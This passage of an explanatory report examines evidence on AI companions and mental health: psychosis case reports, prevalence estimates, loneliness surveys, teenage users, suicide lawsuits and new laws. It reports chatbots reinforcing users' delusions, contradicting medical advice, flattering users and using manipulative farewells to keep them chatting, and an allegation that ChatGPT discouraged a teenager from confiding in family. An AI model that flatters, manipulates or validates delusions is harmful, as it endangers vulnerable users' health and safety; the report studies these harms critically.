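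John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, gives an example of the third in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Someone developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but taking the chatbot away probably wouldn't stop the schizophrenia.

The best evidence for a first episode comes from case reports such as *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026). A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. The man had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not used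 drugs. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is consistent with that, but the man might have become manic without ChatGPT. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, and many people who develop it have no affected relatives. Mania also makes people energetic, talkative and full of plans, so his long hours with ChatGPT could have been an early symptom. His recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the episode, because manic episodes usually end.

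Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report another first episode, in a 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They note that it is unclear how many of the cases reported in the media are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse.

Other cases more clearly involve an illness that had already begun. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already taking antipsychotic medication when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from drug use. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions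 and contradicted medical advice. A chatbot that argues against treatment could prolong an illness even if it did nothing to start it.

A chatbot could also trigger an episode without saying anything delusional. Torous points out that many of the people in these reports stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. An absorbing video game might do the same. If this is the main way chatbots trigger episodes, making them less agreeable would help only to the extent that people spent less time talking to them and slept more.

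### What the records and estimates count

The Human Line Project, a support group founded in 2025, had collected almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. By March 2026, people had submitted 350 cases, according to Futurism.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a much larger figure, estimating that around 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. OpenAI considers its figures rough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

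This estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of the population, more than 2.5 million of them would have it whether or not they used AI. Detection errors could also inflate the estimate, because a system that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week.

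Medical records contain far fewer cases. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Eleven of these had worsened delusions, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Østergaard says there are many more cases, because the search could only find chatbot use that staff had written down.

The most detailed count comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder (0.013% of the total) whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot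 use.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in only three of the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful, although 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. In 18 patients it had amplified symptoms that already existed or were emerging, and in six the AI had become the focus of the delusion. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most had a history of mental health problems.

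Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis turn to AI because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, the illness can lead to chatbot use as well as the other way round. Clinicians may also ask more questions at a first episode, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use.

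Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two aren't comparable, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the idea that a more sycophantic model did more harm, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were growing at the same time.

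Doctors' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, whereas Torous expected a wave of such patients in Boston that never came. Both could be right, because 28 patients in 40 months is less than one a month at a large medical centre.

### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many people became ill and how many could have. The Human Line Project doesn't have the second number, and its count of the first is incomplete because its cases come from people who heard of the group, blamed a chatbot and chose to report it. Some people will never report their delusions because they still believe them.

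Even a complete list of cases wouldn't show whether chatbots increase the risk. Suppose that one person in 4,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, roughly in line with published estimates. Among 800 million users, about 200,000 would become ill every year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in the preceding weeks, and some of their delusions would involve it. We would therefore expect a few hundred striking stories from coincidence alone. But if chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, the 20,000 extra cases would be hard to distinguish from the others on the list.

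The evidence lacks a comparison with similar people who use chatbots much less or not at all. Researchers would need to know how often each group develops psychosis, and to match the groups on age, drug use, sleep and earlier symptoms. They would also need dated chat logs to see which came first, because psychosis often develops gradually and a person may start confiding in an AI after the first changes appear.

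Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, there should already be many more clinical cases, given how popular chatbots are. This is a good argument against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

### An old theme that now answers back

Sceptics also point out that people with psychosis have always incorporated the technology around them into their delusions. In 1810, a book about James Tilly Matthews described his belief that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. A patient described in 1885 thought people were using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" for this pattern, in which the subject of a delusion changes with the times but its form stays much the same. Personalised feeds now feature in delusions too. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and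 Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt social media platforms were reading their thoughts.

This history is a strong reason not to invent a new diagnosis, but a weaker one to think that chatbots make no difference. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but "AI really does talk to you". A person with a delusion about the radio has to read the message into a broadcast meant for everyone, whereas a chatbot in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied told a user directly, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

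Nielsen and Osler accept that chatbots bring something new, because they can feel like company without having an independent view of the world. Other people help us keep hold of a shared reality because they have their own view and sometimes object to ours. Someone talking to a chatbot may believe that they still share a world with others while moving further into a private one, which Nielsen and Osler call "existential drift". They don't claim that this drift always involves delusions, and the idea is a philosophical proposal that nobody has tested.

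Chatbots can also disagree with their users. GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to argue against them, and Bergson and colleagues cite a simulation in which a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely than earlier ones to challenge delusional ideas. Such disagreement may help someone who has only begun to suspect that they are being watched, but it is less likely to help once the belief has become a delusion, because the person may decide that the chatbot is part of the plot.

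## Who benefits and who is most at risk?

If chatbots do worsen delusions, they probably do so in a very small share of users, and a trial that averaged everyone's mental health could easily miss the harm. Milder effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose an AI companion makes 20 of every 100 users less lonely by 4 points each, and the other 80 lonelier by 1 point each. The average change would be zero.

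An average benefit can also be spread evenly or concentrated in a few people. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Everyone might have become slightly less lonely, or one person in ten might have improved by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed.

Researchers can learn who benefits and who is harmed by comparing effects in different groups, such as people with many friends and people with few, but this takes a much larger trial than detecting the average effect. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their effects as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people. Several trials of companions were barely large enough to detect an average effect, so most of the evidence on who gains and who loses comes from surveys.

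### Users with few people to confide in

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is one of the most detailed surveys. It covered 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, how intensely they used chatbots and how freely they confided in them. They also answered six questions about their well-being, and 237 of them donated chat logs.

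Only 11.8% said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in the number of confidants. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people in relationships, although companion users are usually assumed to be single.

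People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used them equally intensely (β = −0.48). The researchers call their coefficients standardised, but well-being appears to be measured in points on the questionnaire's own scale, so the difference is roughly half a point. Well-being was also lower among people whose descriptions of their chatbot, or whose chat logs, indicated companionship use.

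The paper reports that this gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely or confided in them more. Its coefficients imply two quite different patterns, shown in the table.

| | Change in well-being among other users | Change among people mainly seeking companionship |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more intense use | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| One unit more self-disclosure | +0.08 | −0.30 |

Among people seeking companionship, heavier users were no worse off than lighter ones. The well-being gap between companionship seekers and other users widened with heavier use because heavier use was associated with higher well-being among the other users. However, the companionship seekers who confided most had lower well-being. Both patterns depend on only about 130 people, and neither was significant on the researchers' other measures of companionship.

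Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their study can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made anyone unhappy. The chat logs give reason to suspect that unhappiness led people to confide instead. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosures, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and people in that state would report low well-being whatever the chatbot did. The year-long survey of Character.AI users also found little evidence that earlier use lowered later well-being.

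In the paper covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few confidants had lower well-being overall, but those who used chatbots intensely were better off than those who didn't. The association between intense use and higher well-being was also stronger for them than for people with many confidants (about 0.36 points against 0.14). These figures don't support the article's claim that intense use among people with small social networks goes with poor well-being, or the conclusion in some coverage that companions are worst for isolated people.

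That isn't good evidence of a benefit either. According to the paper's supplement, the intensity score included questions such as whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots. Anyone inclined to give cheerful answers would score highly on both intensity and well-being. The link between seeking companionship and well-being did not differ significantly between people with few confidants and people with many, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate difference.

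### Do the well-connected gain while the isolated lose?

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who work at universities in Singapore, published *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* in the same journal in September 2026. They expect people with strong relationships to use companions as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. They expect lonely people to use companions as a substitute, get less practice with others and gradually lose social skills, which the paper calls "social deskilling".

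SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) points out that the article is a framework built on earlier research and contains no new trial. Surveys do support the claim that people with fewer confidants are more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. There is also a precedent from 2002, when the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. They called this a "rich-get-richer" pattern. But the comparison with chatbots is loose, because early internet users were mostly talking to other people.

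The claims about deskilling and widening inequality are still arguments. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users suggests that any widening in the way the article describes would be small. The gap in well-being between people with more and fewer confidants was already about 0.5 points. If seeking companionship really did lower well-being by 0.48 points, a difference of 3 percentage points between the two groups in how many people seek it would add only about 0.01 points to that gap. But everyone in the survey already used Character.AI. If isolated people are also much more likely to start using companions, or to keep using them for years, the effect on inequality could be larger.

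Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companies market companions as a source of connection while designing some of them to deepen dependence, so features that increase engagement may harm users. Lonely people would be most at risk because they have the fewest alternatives. This account of companies' incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much harm results.

### People who say a companion helped them

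The most striking reports of benefit come from people in serious distress. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% of whom were lonely. According to SmarterArticles, thirty of the students volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Because nobody asked the other participants directly, the true number who felt this way could be higher than 30. It is harder to know whether they were right. Suicidal crises often pass, and someone who was talking to Replika when one passed might credit Replika. The study had no comparison group and included only people who were still alive and willing to answer questions about the app, so it could not have counted anyone who died after a conversation went wrong. Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the reports, because a chatbot might well help someone who has nobody to talk to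 in a crisis by keeping them talking until the crisis passes.

SmarterArticles also reads the finding as evidence of substitution, since Replika was doing something that nobody in these students' lives did. But a student who would otherwise have talked to nobody lost nothing, at least that night, by talking to Replika.

*Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, describes other people who defended AI companionship. They cited isolation after migration, relationships they felt unable to leave safely, or a lifetime of exclusion they linked to being neurodivergent. The researchers could not verify these accounts. The comments show why some people consider a companion better than their other options, but they don't show whether it left them better off.

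For socially anxious people, the most promising use of AI companions is probably to practise conversation. *AI Companions* (2026), a report from a workshop that Stanford researchers co-organised with Anthropic, lists low-stakes practice of social skills among the potential benefits, along with support for people who lack other options. It leaves open whether companions help or harm people overall. Practice helps only if it carries over to conversations with people, who interrupt, misunderstand and sometimes reject one another. Researchers could test this by giving socially anxious people a chatbot to rehearse with and then counting the conversations they start with others.

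Evidence on older people is also thin. They prefer companions that don't pretend to be human, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026). This preference doesn't show that such companions benefit them, but it is a reason to doubt that a companion for isolated older people needs to simulate affection.

### Children and teenagers

Teenagers are among the most enthusiastic users of AI companions and among the least studied. As with adults, estimates of how many use them depend heavily on what kind of use is counted. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month, for any purpose, including fun. A Pew Research Center survey from later that year found that 12% of teenagers had turned to chatbots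 for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media concluded that AI companions pose "unacceptable risks" to under-18s and that nobody under that age should use them. Very little of the evidence comes from long-term research on teenagers. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that the four-week ChatGPT trial excluded them. The Character.AI survey also included only adults.

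The stakes are probably higher for teenagers because they are still learning how to be a friend. They learn much of this from difficult moments, such as noticing that they have bored someone or making up after an argument. A companion that never gets bored or holds a grudge gives them no practice at either. An adult who spends a year confiding in a chatbot can return to social skills they already have, but a 13-year-old may not have learned them yet.

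Adolescence is also when people work out who they are, often by trying out different versions of themselves on their friends. A chatbot that praises every version does little to help them choose. But the same acceptance could be valuable to a gay teenager in a hostile town, who may have nowhere else to say for the first time that they are gay. These developmental differences are a reason to expect larger effects in teenagers, both helpful and harmful.

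Young people disagree about AI companions. The Financial Times' *AI companions are not your child's friend*, which draws on regular conversations with children about AI, reports that some find companions creepy. Others, including many at a children's summit on AI, wanted help with their mental health and saw AI as an impartial listener for things they couldn't tell the people around them.

Few studies follow teenagers over time. Green Network Asia reports in an article that 17% to 24% of adolescents become problematically dependent on AI, and that existing mental health conditions seem to make this more likely. The figures match those in *AI Technology Panic* (2024), for which Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. They classed 17% as dependent in the first survey and 24% in the second, so the figures are two measurements of one group, not a range for teenagers in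 general.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether mental health problems or AI dependence came first. Adolescents with more mental health problems were more likely to be dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This resembles the adult research, in which the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use was clearer than the evidence for the reverse. However, the study asked about AI in general, and depending on a chatbot for homework is a different problem from depending on one for companionship.

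### The deaths behind the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that he had become dependent on the chatbot and withdrawn from the people around him. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

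Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. His father, Matthew Raine, told Congress that ChatGPT had gone from a homework helper to a "suicide coach", the Financial Times reports. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Families of several adults have since brought similar cases.

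These cases can establish some things that surveys can't, because a chat log directly records what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger. One authentic log is enough to show that a safeguard failed, and it may also show how, for instance if the replies became less careful as the conversation went on.

We can't tell from a chat log that the person would have lived without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and the same despair that leads to it could also lead someone to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI's two arguments don't settle the matter either, because a bad reply could do the most harm to someone who was already suicidal, and it could make things worse even if the chatbot had suggested getting help a hundred times.

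The lawsuits also can't show how large the risk is. As with the psychosis cases, some of the people who died would have been using chatbots even if chatbots had no effect. They also leave out anyone whom a chatbot helped through a crisis and who survived, just as the Replika survey left out anyone who died.

Even rare failures matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded dangerously to one in a thousand of them, that would be more than a thousand people a week.

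## What can companies, users and lawmakers do about the risks?

Researchers have run large trials with adults on how warm and agreeable an AI should be. The American laws on AI companions already in force deal mainly with crisis referrals and with reminding people that they are talking to software. From 2027, new laws in California and New York will also restrict flattery and simulated affection, but only for under-18s, whom the trials did not study.

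### Making the AI less warm or less agreeable

Reducing an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour directly affects users' attachment, and the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that users lose little in helpfulness or emotional health. The size of the reduction matters because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a very warm companion slightly less warm could increase attachment. The typical 2025 model was already below that peak, so making an ordinary assistant less warm should reduce attachment.

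Much of people's reliance on an AI companion would remain even if the company made it less warm, because discussing personal topics increased reliance more than warmth did. A company can't remove the effect of personal topics without making the companion refuse to discuss people's problems.

The case for making chatbots less sycophantic is based on the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who used a neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than people who used a sycophantic one. The main obstacle is that a company that acts alone may lose users to a more flattering competitor. In a related study, more than half of participants wanted to continue with the sycophantic version when given a choice of three. Because of this commercial risk, there is an argument for rules that bind every company.

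It is also hard to define how a less sycophantic chatbot should behave. One that always disagreed with users would be as uninformative as one that always agreed, since its answers would still depend on their opinions. A better goal is for the chatbot to reach the same verdict whichever side of a dispute the user is on. Developers can test this by describing the same quarrel twice, once as a guest who missed a wedding and once as the bride, and checking whether the model blames the same person both times.

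Developers could also change the ratings that encourage chatbots to be warm and agreeable. The appeal of warmth fades, so ratings collected after a month would favour it much less. But someone who rates a month of advice as bad is judging perhaps 200 replies at once, and the developer has to work out which ones were to blame. The ratings would also leave out people who had stopped using the chatbot.

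The closest test of this idea comes from social media. Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced anger but not attacks on the reader's political opponents, so asking people what they want may solve only some of the problems.

### Reminders, breaks and nudges towards people

A break reminder is meant to interrupt long sessions. California and New York both set the interval at three hours, which is very long compared with the use researchers have studied. In the four-week trial, mild signs of dependence appeared in people who talked to the AI for at most about three and a half hours in total. Someone who confides in a chatbot for half an hour every night would never see a reminder.

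Most users already know that the chatbot is an AI, so reminding them gives them no new information. A warning about flattery does, but the one that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably change what people concluded about their own conflicts.

One objection to these notices is that they could hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Someone who has just described a bereavement may take "you are not talking to a human" as a reminder that nobody is there. The 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards. But those participants were mostly not in distress, and they learned what the chatbot was before they confided in it. Timing could matter a great deal. A notice at the start of a conversation seems safer than one that interrupts someone who is confiding in the chatbot,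 and researchers could easily compare the two.

A chatbot could instead encourage people to contact someone they know. This would target social displacement, but the main companion trials did not compare chatbots that do this with chatbots that don't. The best reason to try it is that texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot did. How the chatbot encourages contact probably matters. Asking "Have you talked to your sister?" may feel like a brush-off, whereas offering to help write the message gives the user something to send.

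If companies gave notice before changing a companion, users could say goodbye or save their conversations. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o both with and without notice, but nobody randomly assigned users to either, so comparing their reactions can't reliably show whether notice helps. Notice may not prevent distress, since people in the four-week trial grew sadder mainly when they knew they were about to lose the AI.

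### What companies say they have changed

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

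That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself. The test measures only what the model writes, and someone encouraged to see friends may not do so. An outside check would be more convincing, such as the audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how apps respond when users say goodbye, which anyone can repeat after a company announces a change. One of the apps they audited never tried to keep users from leaving, so companies can evidently avoid doing this.

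Character.AI went further in November 2025 by ending open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s, about a month after announcing the plan. This removes the risk of those conversations on its own platform, but teenagers can move to another app, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

### What users can do

Taking a break is the best-tested strategy for users. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues found small social benefits, but it tested a complete break enforced by software, which is much stricter than deciding to use ChatGPT less.

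Users can also ask for a less agreeable style in a chatbot's settings. The trials of neutral chatbots suggest that this might help a little, but in those trials the researchers chose the style. Users who choose it themselves can change it back, and are most likely to do so when they want someone to take their side. Most users never change the tone settings, so the default style matters more than the option to change it.

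Making a specific request of a chatbot may work better than asking it to be honest. In a number game that Batista and Griffiths ran, people became much less sure of their guesses when they saw examples that didn't fit. Similarly, someone who suspects a colleague of hostility could ask the chatbot what they would expect to see if the colleague were just busy.

There is only poor evidence that learning how chatbots work protects people from the risks, and in the Aalto University study, people who thought they knew more about AI were the most overconfident. Finding out when a chatbot has been wrong may be more useful than knowing that chatbots flatter people. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people became wary of a bad AI adviser when they found out it had been wrong.

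### What the laws require

The table summarises the main rules.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Notice of AI where users could be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Under-18s | Time limits; memory and notifications off by default; limits on flattery and simulated romance | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
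| New York Article 47 | All users of AI companions | Notice of AI at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York Article 48 | Under-18s | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Users of services offering continuous emotional interaction | Safety assessments; limits on sharing conversation data | In force since 15 July 2026 |
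| EU AI Act | People in the EU | Notice of AI unless it is obvious; ban on harmful manipulation | Both provisions apply |

The first California law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires every companion chatbot to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

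New York's first law requires a similar crisis protocol, and the state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. However, its definition of a companion leaves out systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). A company could argue that this exempts its general-purpose assistant, although most people who seek emotional support from AI use assistants of this kind. California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

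Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, more directly addresses the mechanisms that researchers have studied. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support or flattering excessively. Chatbots must not discourage a child from taking breaks, which would cover some of the manipulative farewells. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Independent auditors must check compliance, but the first audits aren't due until 2029.

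Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and the published text sets no later date for their removal. Most of the replacement duties don't start until July 2027, so as written, the law seems to leave children in California with fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), is broader. It covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with narrow exceptions. It bans features including flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about feelings and any suggestion that the AI has a personal relationship with the child. A violation can cost up to $25,000.

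Both states also restrict chatbots' memory, but the evidence for doing so is weaker. In trials that tested memory, it did little or nothing to strengthen adults' bonds with a chatbot.

New York's version could backfire because it bars a chatbot from using health or personal information that a child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday night, the chatbot may have to respond on Tuesday without using that information. California exempts information needed for a child's safety, but New York's ban has no explicit exception of this kind.

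China's rules apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Companies must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They may not give users' interaction data to third parties (GMT8 Press, 2026, *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*).

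The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for unclear definitions and for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose taking users' mental state into account. Their criticism of the single criterion also applies to the American laws, since an adult in the early stages of psychosis may need more protection than a contented 17-year-old. But to assess users' mental state, a company would have to monitor them for signs of illness.

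The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmfully exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act does not explicitly list loneliness, and a farewell that keeps someone chatting for another minute would probably not count as causing significant harm. The Act also requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, except where this is obvious, as it is to most users of a companion app.

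In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry could reveal internal data that outside researchers lack, but it does not itself require any company to change a chatbot, and the commission has not set rules for AI companions.

A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to contest state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. States have also begun to apply older laws to AI. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

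### Should adults be left to choose?

One objection to limiting the use of AI companions is that it would be paternalistic, because adults are entitled to spend their evenings with a chatbot if they want to, especially when average harms are so small. Few people would want the state to limit word games, yet according to De Freitas, a follow-up four weeks after the trial that compared Replika with word games found that the games were more habit-forming.

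The comparison has limits, because Guingrich and Graziano did not study people who sought out a companion and now spend hours with it. Some of those people may want to stop but be unable to, and leaving them alone would not respect their choice.

The objection is stronger against some measures than others. A notice or a less warm default leaves adults free to choose, and a ban on manipulative goodbye messages makes it easier for them to leave when they want to. A compulsory time limit for adults would be much harder to justify on the current evidence. The American laws mostly follow this distinction, since their strictest rules protect children.

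### Losing support and proving one's age

Restrictions could also take away support that some people value and can't easily replace. Replika's sudden change in 2023 distressed some users, and a teenager who can't confide in their family may lose their only listener. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred under-18s from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, according to a California Legislature analysis. Adam's Law lets children keep using chatbots, which is partly why OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

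Supporters of restrictions can reply that a chatbot may also delay better help. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) lists delays in seeking professional care among the concerns about companions but does not measure them. This argument is weakest for people who have no better help available. For them, a rule that makes the chatbot refer a crisis to a human is easier to defend than one that stops it from discussing their problems. New York's ban on unprompted questions about feelings falls between the two, because the chatbot can still answer a child who raises the subject.

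If protections apply only to children, companies have to find out who is a child, so adults have to prove their age as well. This is more intrusive for a chatbot than for most websites, because the company might be able to connect a user's identity with their most private confessions. Eichen and Leong explain that California's proposed standards would allow companies to estimate age from a user's face or check government identification, but not to accept the user's own word.

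Lawmakers have tried to limit how much personal information age checks reveal. In California, a phone's operating system can tell an app only which of four age brackets the user is in. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless other laws require them to keep it. These safeguards help only if companies follow them, and face scans will still misjudge some adults' ages.

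California also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. That solves the privacy problem but makes the paternalism problem worse, because adults would also have the two-hour daily limit until the company actually knew they weren't children.
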